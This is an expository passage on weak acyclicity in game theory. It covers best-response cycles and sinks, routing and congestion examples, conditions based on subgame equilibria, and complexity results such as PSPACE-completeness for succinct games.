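A cycle in the graph proves that a game is not acyclic, but the game may still be weakly acyclic, because play may be able to leave the cycle and reach an equilibrium. Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on how data travels between the independently run networks that make up the internet.

Three nodes, numbered 1, 2 and 3, send traffic to a destination d. Each node chooses only its next hop, the neighbour to which it forwards its traffic, and its payoff depends on the whole path that the traffic then takes. Write 132d for the path from 1 through 3 and 2 to d. The nodes rank the paths as follows:

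- Node 1 prefers 132d to 1d, and 1d to 13d.
- Node 2 prefers 213d to 2d, and 2d to 21d.
- Node 3 prefers 321d to 3d, and 3d to 32d.

Every other path, such as 12d, is as bad as having no connection. Each node therefore prefers to route through one particular neighbour, but only if that neighbour routes through the remaining node. If the neighbour sends its traffic straight to d, the node prefers to do the same.

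The only pure equilibrium is the profile in which all three nodes send their traffic directly to d. The game nevertheless has a cycle of six best-response moves:

| Paths in use | Move that continues the cycle | Move that leads to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1d, 2d, 32d | Node 1 switches to 132d | Node 3 switches to 3d |
| 132d, 2d, 32d | Node 3 switches to 3d | – |
| 13d, 2d, 3d | Node 2 switches to 213d | Node 1 switches to 1d |
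| 13d, 213d, 3d | Node 1 switches to 1d | – |
| 1d, 21d, 3d | Node 3 switches to 321d | Node 2 switches to 2d |
| 1d, 21d, 321d | Node 2 switches to 2d | – |

One node's switch can change another node's path. For example, when node 3 switches to 3d in the second row, node 1's traffic still goes through node 3 but now takes 13d, which node 1 ranks below the direct route.

A temporary fault is enough to start the cycle. If the link between node 2 and d fails, node 2 sends its traffic through node 1, and node 3 can then use its preferred path, 321d. The network is then in the state shown in the last row of the table. When the link comes back, node 2 switches to its direct route, and the network moves to the state in the first row.

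Play could then continue round the cycle forever, even though all three nodes keep getting turns. But half of the profiles on the cycle have an exit that is one best response away from the equilibrium. If each of the two nodes that would gain by moving is equally likely to go first, the chance of passing all three exits in one trip round the cycle is 1 in 8. Fabrikant and colleagues note that every other profile also has a best-response path to the equilibrium. The cycle is therefore not a sink, and the game is weakly acyclic under best response. If every node always has a positive probability of moving next, the network reaches the equilibrium with probability 1.

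A scheduler could also help here. From any profile on the cycle, it can wait for the next exit and then select the node whose move leads to the equilibrium. The corner of the previous game has no exit for a scheduler to use.

### Better responses and best responses

If a game is weakly acyclic under best response, it is also weakly acyclic under better response, because the two versions have the same pure equilibria and every best-response path is also a path in the better-response graph. For the same reason, any weak potential for best responses is also one for better responses.

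The converse is false, as the H, T, X game shows. Milchtaich arranges the main properties in order of strength, and each of the following implies the next:

1. acyclicity under better response
2. acyclicity under best response
3. weak acyclicity under best response
4. weak acyclicity under better response.

Adding arcs therefore makes acyclicity harder to satisfy, because a new arc can create a cycle. It makes weak acyclicity easier to satisfy when the new arc provides a way out of a cycle.

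The equivalence fails if one combines the usual definitions from different papers, which is an easy mistake to make. Weak acyclicity usually refers to better responses, whereas sink equilibria, as Goemans and colleagues first used them, refer to best responses. The H, T, X game is weakly acyclic under better responses, yet its four-profile loop is a sink equilibrium under best responses. Fabrikant and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the same kind of move in both definitions.

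In the H, T, X game, a player who takes the smaller gain soon does better than before. This is not always so. Apt and Simon give another game that is weakly acyclic under better response only:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

From Top–Left, the only best responses lead to Middle–Left, Middle–Centre, Top–Centre and back to Top–Left. Play can leave this loop only if Column, at Top–Centre, switches to Right, which gives Column 1, instead of Left, which gives 2. Row then switches to Bottom, which brings play to the only pure equilibrium, where Column gets 0. If play had stayed in the loop, with each profile equally frequent, Column would have averaged ¾.

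Whether such an exit matters depends on how the players find their moves. A player who compares all the strategies and picks the most profitable would never use it, but one who tries strategies at random and keeps any improvement sometimes would.

### Ties

Ties can break the equivalence even when both sides use the same graph. In the following game, Row chooses H, T or Z, and Column chooses h or t:

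| | h | t |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Z** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |

The top two rows are again Matching Pennies. The only pure equilibrium is Zh, where Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. It is not strict, because Row also gets 2 at Hh.

Suppose first that players move only when they gain. Play then goes from Hh to Ht, from Ht to Tt, and from Tt to Th. At Th, Row has two best responses, H and Z, which both raise Row's payoff from 0 to 2. Choosing H returns play to Hh, and choosing Z leads to Zh, where play stops. From Zt, Column can move to Zh. Every profile can reach Zh, so {Zh} is the only sink and the game is weakly acyclic under both better and best response.

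Now suppose an indifferent player may also move. At Zh, Row can switch to H without losing anything, and Column then gains by switching to t. Play can follow the cycle and return to Zh, so Zh, Hh, Ht, Tt and Th all belong to one component. No arc leads from any of them to Zt, so these five profiles form the only sink, even though there is still a path from every profile to a pure equilibrium.

The proof fails here because it relied on a pure equilibrium having no arc out, which is no longer true of Zh. The difference also matters for long-run play. If players move only when they gain, a random walk that reaches Zh stays there. Suppose instead that a randomly selected player chooses with equal probability among all their best replies, including the current strategy if it is one. The walk then spends a third of its time at Zh and a sixth at each of the other four profiles in the sink.

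The equivalence is restored if we define weak acyclicity to mean that every profile has a path to a profile with no arc out. In any finite directed graph, every vertex can reach a vertex with no arc out if and only if every sink is a single vertex. The proof is the same as before and doesn't depend on payoffs. The vertices with no arc out are the pure equilibria in the better-response and best-response graphs, but only the strict pure equilibria in the best-reply graph and the graph of better-or-equal responses.

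In graphs where tied moves count, "equilibrium" must therefore mean strict equilibrium, both in the definition of weak acyclicity and at the start of the backward search. The game above has no strict equilibrium, so it is not weakly acyclic in those graphs, which agrees with its five-profile sink. If the search started from Zh anyway, it would mark all six profiles and wrongly classify the game as weakly acyclic.

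Young's original definition counts moves between tied best replies, so the game above is weakly acyclic in the modern sense but not in Young's.

Conversely, a game can be weakly acyclic only in Young's sense. Suppose two players have the strategies H, T and K, and a third player chooses between a and b. Under a, the first two play Matching Pennies with H and T, and K is always worse for them than either. Under b, K is always best for the first two. The third player gets 1 if the first two both play K and the third plays b, and 0 otherwise. While the first two cycle through H and T under a, the third player gets 0 from either strategy. If players move only when they gain, play never leaves this cycle. If tied moves also count, as in Young's definition, the third player can switch to b and the other two can then switch to K, which gives a strict equilibrium.

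Published definitions are not always careful about whether an improvement move must strictly raise the mover's payoff. Mirrokni and Skopalik allow moves that leave it unchanged, but they also state that every pure equilibrium is a sink by itself. Both can be true only if indifferent players do not move. *On incremental deployability* avoids the ambiguity by stating the equivalence for strictly profitable moves.

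A computer program also needs to record every tied best response as a separate arc. Many routines for finding the highest payoff in a line return only the first position when several payoffs tie. In the game above, such a routine would record Row's move from Th to Hh and omit the equally good move to Zh. The program would then report two sinks, the equilibrium and a four-profile loop, and wrongly conclude that the game is not weakly acyclic under best response.

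In a strict game, none of these problems can arise, but the choice between better and best responses still matters. For example, small changes to the payoffs can remove all the ties in the H, T, X game without adding or removing any exit from the loop.

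## Proving weak acyclicity from the structure of a game

The backward search needs the whole payoff table, but in some families of games the rules alone guarantee that every profile has a path to a pure equilibrium, so one proof covers games of any size. Johnston and colleagues show that large games with a pure equilibrium and no ties are typically weakly acyclic, but a particular game of this kind may not be.

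### Potential games

The easiest case is a game with an ordinary potential, because such a game is acyclic and therefore weakly acyclic.

The classic examples are the congestion games that Robert Rosenthal described in 1973. In the simplest kind, each player chooses one resource, such as a road, and everyone who chooses resource *k* gets the same payoff Sₖ(m), where *m* is the number of users. If nₖ players use resource *k*, the potential is

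P = Σₖ [Sₖ(1) + Sₖ(2) + … + Sₖ(nₖ)].

When a player leaves resource *k* for resource *j*, the sum P loses Sₖ(nₖ) and gains Sⱼ(nⱼ + 1). These are the player's old and new payoffs, so P rises by exactly what the player gains.

### Deleting strategies that are never best replies

A strategy is never a best reply if, whatever pure strategies the others choose, the player has something better. Deleting all such strategies may leave others that are never best replies in the smaller game, so the deletion can continue in rounds. It solves the game if every profile that survives is a pure equilibrium. Apt and Simon give this example:

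| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Bottom is never a best reply, so we eliminate it first. Centre was a best reply only to Bottom, so we eliminate it next. We then eliminate Middle, which was a best reply only to Centre, and finally Right. Only Top–Left remains.

If deletion solves a game, the game is weakly acyclic under best response. Milchtaich proves this with a weak potential. The height of a strategy is the number of rounds of deletion it survives, and the height of a profile is the average height of its strategies. In the example, Top has height 4, Middle 2 and Bottom 0, and Left has height 4, Centre 1 and Right 3.

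In any profile that is not an equilibrium, let *k* be the lowest height among the strategies, and let *i* be a player whose strategy has height *k*. All the strategies in the profile are still present after *k* rounds, and the next round deletes *i*'s strategy because it is not a best reply to anything that remains. Player *i*'s best reply to the others' current strategies survives that round because those strategies are still present. Its height is therefore greater than *k*, and switching to it raises the height of the profile.

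Other moves may lower the height. At Bottom–Left in the example, Row's best response raises the height from 2 to 4, but Column's best response, Centre, lowers it to ½. Better responses can even cycle, from Top–Centre to Middle–Centre, Middle–Right, Top–Right and back to Top–Centre.

Best responses cannot cycle in this example or in any two-player game that deletion solves. Iimura (2015), in *On the IENBR-solvability of two-person finite games*, proves that deletion solves a two-player game exactly when the game has no best-response cycle and its equilibria form what John Nash called a strong solution. Any unique strict equilibrium meets the second condition. With three players, best responses can cycle even in a game that deletion solves. Apt and Simon show that a scheduler can still guarantee an equilibrium by always selecting the player who has gone longest without playing a best response.

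This result covers, for example, the beauty contest, in which three or more players each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and those closest to two-thirds of the average share a prize of 1. Even the three-player game has a million profiles, but repeated deletion shows that play starting from any of them can reach the only equilibrium, where everyone names 1.

### Games with perfect information

In a game with perfect information, players move in turn and see everything that has happened so far. A strategy specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to decide. Nikolai Kukushkin proved in 2002 that every finite game of this kind is weakly acyclic under best response, although best responses may still cycle.

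In a small example from Milchtaich, player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 then replies with *l* or *r*. Player 2's plan *rl* means "reply *r* to L and *l* to R".

| | *ll* | *lr* | *rl* | *rr* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **R** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Suppose that player 1 plays L and player 2's plan is *rl*. Player 1 gains by switching to R. Player 2 then switches to *lr* to reply to R with *r*. Player 1 now gets 0 and returns to L, and player 2 returns to *rl*, which completes a cycle of four best responses.

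The trouble comes from player 2's first switch. Only the reply to R matters at that moment, but player 2 also changes the reply to L from a good one to a bad one. Switching to *rr* would have given player 2 the same payoff, and player 1 would then have returned to L, ending play at the game's only pure equilibrium.

Milchtaich calls a change of plan parsimonious if the new plan gives a strictly higher payoff than every other plan that mixes actions from the old and new plans. Player 2's switch from *rl* to *lr* is not parsimonious, because *rr* mixes the two plans and gives at least as high a payoff as *lr*. A player who can gain by changing plans always has a parsimonious best response, because the player can drop the unnecessary parts of a wasteful change without lowering the payoff.

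Parsimonious moves cannot cycle. If they did, there would be a decision point where the action changes during the cycle while no action below it in the tree changes. Each change there must raise the deciding player's payoff from that point on, because otherwise the player could keep the old action there, make any other changes, and do at least as well. Since the actions below stay fixed, this payoff rises with every change, and the player can never return to an earlier action. A priority rule that allows only parsimonious moves therefore has no cycles, so the game is weakly acyclic.

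If each player has only one decision point, every move is parsimonious, and the game is acyclic under better response.

### Congestion and coordination

Rosenthal's potential requires all the users of a resource to get the same payoff. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, lets each player value the resources differently and proves that the game is still weakly acyclic under best response, on three conditions:

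- Each player chooses exactly one resource, and all players choose from the same list.
- A player's payoff from a resource never rises when more players use it.
- Every player adds the same amount to the crowding.

With *n* players and *r* resources, a path of at most *rn*(*n* + 1)/2 best responses leads from each profile to an equilibrium. For 20 players and 5 resources, the bound is 1,050 moves in a game with about 95 trillion profiles.

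The proof adds players one at a time. Suppose everyone except one newcomer is playing a best response. The newcomer moves to a better resource and crowds it, which may drive out one of its users, who then crowds another resource, and so on. Each mover joins a resource when it is at its most crowded and the others are at their least crowded, so the choice remains a best response and each player moves at most once in this chain. The gap the newcomer left may then attract another player, whose departure leaves another gap. In this second chain no player returns to a resource they have left, so each moves at most *r* − 1 times. The two chains together take at most *rn* moves, and summing over 1, 2, …, *n* players gives the bound.

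Best responses can cycle here too. In an example with three players and three resources, each player has a favourite, a second choice and a resource they never want to use. With the payoffs multiplied by 6 to avoid fractions, they are:

| | Favourite (4 alone, −2 shared) | Second choice (2 alone, −1 shared) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Player 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Player 3** | 2 | 1 |

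Write 211 for the profile in which player 1 uses resource 2 and the others use resource 1. Best responses can then follow the cycle

211 → 311 → 331 → 332 → 232 → 212 → 211.

At each of these profiles, a second player could also gain by moving, and that player's best response leads directly to an equilibrium. If the two players are equally likely to move first, the chance of completing one round is 1 in 64.

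Without the third condition, a game may have no pure equilibrium. Milchtaich's motivation came partly from ecology, where animals spread across feeding patches and a stronger competitor may take more of the food than a weaker one. The 1996 paper constructs a game with players of weights 1, 2 and 3, in which each player has two usable resources and always wants to do the opposite of the player before them in a ring. Three players cannot all do this at once, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

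Apt and Simon study a coordination game on a ring of *n* players. A player gets 1 for matching the player before them, −1 for failing to match, and 0 for a neutral option available to everyone. If the first player in ring order with a negative payoff always switches to the neutral option, the game reaches an equilibrium in at most *n* better responses. If players may make only best responses, some path still reaches an equilibrium in at most 2*n* − 2 moves.

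### One equilibrium in every subgame

Fabrikant and colleagues looked for a condition for weak acyclicity that doesn't depend on a particular kind of game. They considered subgames, the games left after deleting some strategies while each player keeps at least one. They proved that if every subgame, including the whole game, has exactly one pure equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic under best response.

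The condition rules out ties. If a player gets the same payoff from two strategies against some choice by the others, the subgame that contains only the two resulting profiles has two equilibria. Therefore, every player always has a single best response.

For a profile s in a game G, let R(s) be the set of profiles that best responses can reach from s. Let H be the subgame in which each player keeps only the strategies they use somewhere in R(s). The proof needs the fact that every best-response path in H that starts at s is also a best-response path in G. Suppose such a path has followed best responses in G as far as a profile t, and player *j* moves next. Since *j* can gain at t, *j* has a best response in G, and it leads to another profile in R(s). H therefore contains that strategy, so it is also *j*'s best response in H.

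The theorem follows by induction on the size of the game. A game with one profile is trivially weakly acyclic. Now take a larger game G, assume the theorem holds for all its smaller subgames, and let e be the only equilibrium of G. Choose any starting profile s and form H as above.

**If H contains e**, let *j* be a player with more than one strategy in G. Since H contains *j*'s equilibrium strategy, some profile t in R(s) uses it. Fixing *j* at that strategy gives a smaller subgame, in which e is still an equilibrium and so the only one. By assumption, a best-response path in this subgame leads from t to e. Only the other players move along it, and they have the same options as in G, so it is also a best-response path in G. The path from s to t followed by this one leads from s to e.

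**If H does not contain e**, H is smaller than G, so a best-response path in H leads from s to H's only equilibrium, f. By the preliminary fact, this is also a path in G, so f belongs to R(s). Since f is not e, some player can gain at f in G. That player's best response leads to another profile in R(s), so H contains that strategy. The player can then also gain at f in H, which contradicts f being an equilibrium of H, so this case never occurs.

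The three-node network with the six-move cycle is an example, if each node chooses only between its direct link to d and the neighbour on its favourite path. Suppose node 1's choice is fixed. If it sends its traffic directly to d, node 2 does best to do the same, and then so does node 3. If it sends its traffic through node 3, node 3 does best to use its direct link and node 2 does best to go through node 1. Either way there is exactly one equilibrium, and by symmetry the same is true when node 2 or node 3 is fixed. Subgames with only one active node have one equilibrium because there are no ties, and the whole game also has one, so the theorem applies even though best responses can cycle. Deleting strategies does not help with this game, because every strategy is a best reply to some choice by the other nodes.

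The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Milchtaich's perfect-information game, the subgame in which player 2 has only the plans *rl* and *lr* has no pure equilibrium, yet the full game is weakly acyclic.

### When subgames have several equilibria

Yamamori and Takahashi (2002), in *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition*, proved that a two-player game is weakly acyclic under best response if every subgame has at least one pure equilibrium, even if some subgames have several.

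To see why, suppose such a game has a best-response sink Q with more than one profile. Let H be the subgame formed by the strategies that appear in Q, and let (f₁, f₂) be an equilibrium of H. Row plays f₁ at some profiles in Q. If Column is not playing a best response at one of these profiles, Column can move to f₂, so (f₁, f₂) is in Q. But at every profile in Q, some player can gain by a move that stays in Q, and hence in H, so (f₁, f₂) cannot be an equilibrium of H. If Column is playing a best response at all of these profiles, play can reach one of them only through a best response by Row. Both players are then playing best responses there, so the profile is an equilibrium of the whole game and cannot belong to Q.

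The argument relies on Column being able to complete the equilibrium in a single move once Row plays f₁. With three or more players, each player may play their part of an equilibrium at some time without all of them ever doing so at once.

Fabrikant and colleagues found a counterexample with three players and two strategies each, 0 and 1. In profile 010, player 2 plays 1 and the others play 0.

| Profile | Payoffs | Profitable moves |
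|---|---|---|
| 010 | 1, 2, 2 | Player 1 moves to 110 |
| 110 | 2, 1, 2 | Player 2 moves to 100 |
| 100 | 2, 2, 1 | Player 3 moves to 101 |
| 101 | 1, 2, 2 | Player 1 moves to 001 |
| 001 | 2, 1, 2 | Player 2 moves to 011 |
| 011 | 2, 2, 1 | Player 3 moves to 010 |
| 111 | 0, 0, 0 | Players 1, 2 and 3 move to 011, 101 and 110 |
| 000 | 2, 2, 2 | None |

The first six profiles form a sink, and 000 is a sink by itself. Every subgame nevertheless has a pure equilibrium. Three profiles in the cycle, 100, 010 and 001, each differ from 000 in one player's strategy, but that player gets 2 either way and so has no reason to switch.

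The proof of the theorem shows how extra equilibria in a subgame can keep players from reaching an equilibrium of the full game. When player 1 is fixed at 0, its strategy in the equilibrium 000, the subgame for players 2 and 3 has two equilibria, 000 and 010. At 010, neither player 2 nor player 3 gains by deviating, so they never go on to 000. Once player 1 is free to move again, it moves to 110, and the cycle continues. If the subgame had only one equilibrium, players 2 and 3 could have reached 000.

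More generally, if exactly one player wants to move at each profile of a cycle, deleting the strategy that this player wants to switch to can make the profile an equilibrium of the resulting subgame. A subgame can therefore look stable because it has an equilibrium that is part of a cycle in the full game.

The 2×2×2 example depends on ties. In a strict game, a profile that differs from an equilibrium in only one player's strategy cannot belong to a sink with more than one profile, because that player would gain by moving to the equilibrium. In a strict 2×2×2 game with equilibrium 000, only 110, 101, 011 and 111 could belong to such a sink. The first three are neighbours of 111 but not of each other, so these four profiles cannot contain a cycle. Any strict 2×2×2 game with a pure equilibrium is therefore weakly acyclic.

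For larger strict games, Fabrikant and colleagues also need an equilibrium in every subgame, and even that is enough only for 2×2×M and 2×3×M games, where M is any number of strategies. The full results by size are:

| Condition | 2×M | 3×3 and larger | 2×2×2 | Larger 2×2×M and 2×3×M | 3×3×3, 2×4×4 and larger | Four or more players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole game has a pure equilibrium | Yes | No | If strict | No | No | No |
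| Every subgame has at least one | Yes | Yes | If strict | If strict | No | No |
| Every subgame has exactly one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the condition guarantees weak acyclicity under best response. "No" means that some game of that size meets the condition but is not weakly acyclic even under better response. "If strict" means "Yes" for games without ties and "No" for games with ties.

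The larger counterexamples keep the cycle away from the equilibrium by surrounding it with low payoffs, which Fabrikant and colleagues call a "sheath". Their construction for four or more players is the simplest. Seat four players in a ring and let each choose 0 or 1. If all choose 1, everyone gets 4, and this is the only pure equilibrium. Play can also follow the cycle

1000 → 1100 → 0100 → 0110 → 0010 → 0011 → 0001 → 1001 → 1000.

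At each profile of the cycle, the player who moves next gets 2 and the others get 3. In the remaining seven profiles, which form the sheath, each player gets 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0.

The player whose turn it is raises their payoff from 2 to 3 by following the cycle. Any move into the sheath cuts the mover's payoff to 1 or 0, and any move backwards along the cycle cuts it from 3 to 2. No profile in the cycle has more than two 1s, so at least two players would have to change before everyone received 4. The eight profiles therefore form a sink, although there are no ties.

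Every subgame still has a pure equilibrium. If the subgame includes 1111, then 1111 is an equilibrium. Otherwise at least one player can no longer choose 1, which breaks the cycle. If part of the cycle remains, following it until the next move is unavailable leads to an equilibrium of the subgame. If none of it remains, only sheath profiles are left, and the profile in which every player chooses their highest available number is an equilibrium.

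The 3×3×3 and 2×4×4 examples work the same way. Each player's payoff is 5 at the equilibrium, 4 or 5 at profiles in the cycle, and at most 3 at every other profile. The cycle uses every strategy of every player, so deleting any strategy breaks the cycle.

*Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players* (Iimura, 2017) extends the theorem to games whose subgames can have several equilibria, as long as the equilibria of every subgame form a strong solution. A strong solution requires that at least one equilibrium exists and that players can combine their strategies from different equilibria and still be at an equilibrium. It also requires that if a player can leave an equilibrium without changing their own payoff, the resulting profile is an equilibrium too. The 2×2×2 game fails this last condition, because player 1 can switch from 000 to 100 without changing their payoff, but 100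 is not an equilibrium.

Iimura applies this result to unilaterally competitive games, in which a change of strategy raises the mover's payoff exactly when it lowers everyone else's. Matching Pennies, a two-player example, has no pure equilibrium, but every finite unilaterally competitive game with three or more players is weakly acyclic under best response. The third player matters because, while one player keeps the same strategy, each profitable move by the others lowers that player's payoff, so the others cannot cycle and must eventually stop moving. If the first player then switches to a best response and the others move until they stop again, Iimura proves that the first player ends up better off than when the others last stopped. This can happen only finitely many times, so play reaches an equilibrium.

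### Checking the condition

For a game small enough to write out, checking every subgame is usually harder than testing weak acyclicity directly. A game with *n* players and *k* strategies each has (2ᵏ − 1)ⁿ subgames. A two-player game with ten strategies each has 100 profiles but more than a million subgames. The theorem is more useful when a game's rules imply that every subgame has exactly one equilibrium.

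If each player has two strategies, geometry gives a faster way to check the condition. The profiles are the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, and the subgames are its faces. The condition requires every face to have exactly one corner with no arc out within that face. Mathematicians call this a unique sink orientation, and *Unique Sink Orientations of Grids is in Unique End of Potential Line* (2022) uses the corresponding definition for any number of strategies.

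*Pseudo Unique Sink Orientations* (2017) proves that testing one pair of opposite corners in each face is enough. A pair passes if at least one of the face's active players wants to switch at exactly one of the two corners. Matching Pennies fails because Column wants to switch at both HH and TT, while Row wants to switch at neither. With n players, the test requires checking 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs, or about 3.5 billion for 20 players, whereas comparing all pairs of corners requires on the order of 4ⁿ checks, or about a trillion.

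For games with a compressed description, Fabrikant and colleagues place the unique-equilibrium condition in the complexity class Π₃P, provided that it is easy to check whether a given profile is an equilibrium. This class covers statements of the form "for every subgame there is a profile such that, for every other profile, …". Π₃P lies within PSPACE and is probably much smaller, whereas testing weak acyclicity is PSPACE-complete in many such games. The complexity is lower still when each player has two strategies, because two profiles that fail the pair test are enough to disprove the condition.

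This doesn't provide a fast algorithm, and Fabrikant and colleagues left open whether one exists. *Pseudo Unique Sink Orientations* reports a hardness result for cubes described by a compact circuit, but part of the difficulty is checking that the circuit gives each edge a single direction. The payoffs in a game without ties guarantee a single direction for each edge, so the result does not show that the condition is hard to check for games.

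## Games too large to write out

A game with fifty players and two strategies per player has 2⁵⁰ strategy profiles, or about a quadrillion, and its payoff table has fifty times as many entries. Yet a page or two can describe many games of this size. A description of a congestion game lists which resources each strategy uses and what each resource costs for every possible number of users. With 20 resources, it needs at most 1,000 costs. In a graphical game, the players are the vertices of a graph, and each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their neighbours' strategies. If every player has three neighbours and two strategies, the description needs 16 payoffs per player, or 800 in total.

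Game theorists call such a description succinct. Finding the sinks takes near-linear time in the size of the payoff table, but here the table is exponentially larger than the description. For many kinds of succinct game, there is strong evidence that no algorithm working directly from the description can find the sinks quickly in every case.

### Three complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory they require as the input gets longer. The input here is the game's description. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Three classes matter for sinks:

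- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.
- PLS, short for polynomial local search, contains problems that ask for a solution that no small change improves, where a computer can quickly find an improving change if there is one.
- PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes.

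A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete if it also belongs to the class. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible short proof in turn and reuse the same memory. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Whether a game has a pure equilibrium is typically a question in NP, because a computer given an equilibrium only has to check that no player gains by deviating. Questions about sinks concern paths, which may be too long to write down, but they still belong to PSPACE. Suppose we want to know whether play can get from profile s to profile t in at most 2⁵⁰ moves. A program can try every profile m as a midpoint and test whether play can get from s to m, and from m to t, in at most 2⁴⁹ moves each. It tests each half in the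 same way, until only single moves are left. The running time is very long, but the program never has to store more than about fifty midpoints at once. To decide whether s is in a sink, it can go through all the profiles and check that each one reachable from s can also reach s.

### Three questions about sinks

Mirrokni and Skopalik ask three questions about a succinct game:

1. Does a given profile belong to a sink?
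2. Does the game have a sink with more than one profile?
3. Does the game have a pure equilibrium?

A "yes" to the second question means that the game is not weakly acyclic. Reversing the answers to a PSPACE-complete question gives another PSPACE-complete question, so testing weak acyclicity is PSPACE-complete if the second question is.

They answer the questions for several kinds of game. In a weighted congestion game, some players add more to the congestion on a resource than others. In a player-specific congestion game, each player has their own costs for using the resources. Valid-utility games, which a later section defines, tie the players' payoffs to a measure of social value. In a two-sided market, each active player applies to a set of passive partners, and each partner accepts the applicant it ranks highest. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose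 each strategy but not on who they are.

| Kind of game | In a sink? | Sink with more than one profile? | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted congestion | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
| Player-specific congestion | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
| Valid-utility | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
| Two-sided market | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
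| Anonymous, with a fixed number of strategies | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Fast algorithm |
| Graphical | PSPACE-complete | – | NP-hard |
| Internet routing | PSPACE-complete | – | NP-hard |

The answers to the first question in the last two rows come from *The complexity of game dynamics* (Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, 2008), which began this line of work. A dash means that Mirrokni and Skopalik list no result. Hakim and colleagues add that finding the sinks is also PSPACE-complete for other succinct descriptions, such as game trees and games in which players have private information.

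For internet routing, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou also studied a question similar to the second. According to *12 Games*, lecture slides from the University of Illinois, they proved that deciding whether a given set of routing preferences can oscillate is PSPACE-complete. This result is about whether a network has a cycle, not whether it has a sink with more than one profile, since a network that can oscillate may still be weakly acyclic, as the three-node example showed.

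The NP-hardness proof for two-sided markets turns a logical formula into a game. Each variable becomes a player whose two strategies, true and false, always give the same payoff. Each clause becomes a pair of players who keep switching strategies in a cycle, each responding to the other, unless the variables satisfy the clause. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-complete problem. Pure equilibria of these markets correspond to stable matchings, so deciding whether a stable matching exists is also NP-hard.

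Anonymous games are the exception in the last column. If 50 players choose between A and B, the number who choose A can take only 51 values. For each value, a program can find which strategies each player would be content with, then check whether it can give everyone such a strategy with exactly that number choosing A. This determines whether an equilibrium exists, but not whether play can reach one.

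The hardness of the first question also affects predictions of long-run play. A random walk that starts at s visits s with positive long-run frequency if s is in a sink, and with zero long-run frequency otherwise. Estimating this frequency to within a fixed factor would distinguish zero from a positive number and so answer the first question. Mirrokni and Skopalik conclude that even approximating the frequency is hard. The argument doesn't apply to estimates with a fixed margin of error, such as one percentage point, because they may not distinguish zero from a small positive number.

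### A congestion game that runs a computer program

The proof for weighted congestion games turns a Turing machine, a model of a computer, into a game. The machine has a tape of cells, a head at one cell, and an internal state. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, which state it enters, and where the head moves. Machines with a limited length of tape can solve every problem in PSPACE, so a fast way to predict whether such a machine halts would solve all of these problems quickly.

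Mirrokni and Skopalik first modify the machine so that it either halts or keeps returning to its starting configuration forever. The new machine halts if the original computation ends with one answer, and wipes its tape and restarts if it ends with the other. It also restarts if the computation runs out of tape, or if a counter shows that it has taken more steps than there are possible configurations and is therefore repeating itself. The restarts are necessary because a profile belongs to a sink only if play can return to it.

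One player's strategies are the Turing machine's states, another's are the head's positions, and each tape cell has a player whose strategies are the possible symbols. These players' choices describe the machine's configuration. A transition player carries out the instructions, several control players with two strategies each keep track of progress, and a clock player starts each new round.

Every strategy of the state, head, cell and control players uses two resources of its own, α and β, which are free to a single user. Sharing an α-resource costs 1, and sharing a β-resource costs a huge amount M. The transition player's strategies use many of the same resources, which allows influence in both directions:

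- If a strategy of the transition player uses the β-resources of every state except q, the transition player can afford it only when the state player is at q.
- If it uses the α-resources of every state except q′, the state player can avoid a cost of 1 by moving to q′.

Each step of the machine takes one round of improving moves. The table leaves out the transition player's small costs for sharing α-resources.

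| Transition player's strategy | Cost | Moves that the other players then make |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | None |
| Read | 80 | A control player records which instruction applies |
| Write | 60 | The state, head and cell players move to the machine's next configuration, and a second control player records this |
| Verify | 40 | A third control player records that the step is complete |
| Done | 20 | The clock player leaves, and the first two control players reset |
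| Wait | 0 | The clock player returns, which raises the cost of Wait to 100, and the third control player resets |

The transition player gains about 20 with each move down the table but cannot skip ahead. Until the other players have made the moves in one row, the strategy in the next row either includes a β-resource that is in use or, for the final Wait, may still cost 100. Taking part costs the clock player 100, or 120 while the transition player is at Done, and staying out costs 110. The clock player therefore leaves when the transition player reaches Done and comes back once the transition player has returned to Wait.

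If the state player reaches the halting state, the transition player can switch to another strategy, Halt, which then carries no penalty. After that, no player can gain by changing strategy, so play has reached a pure equilibrium. Let s be the profile at the start of a round, with the tape blank and the machine in its starting state. If the machine halts, play can leave s for an equilibrium and never return. If the machine runs forever, play returns to s each time the machine restarts. Therefore, s is in a sink exactly when the machine runs forever.

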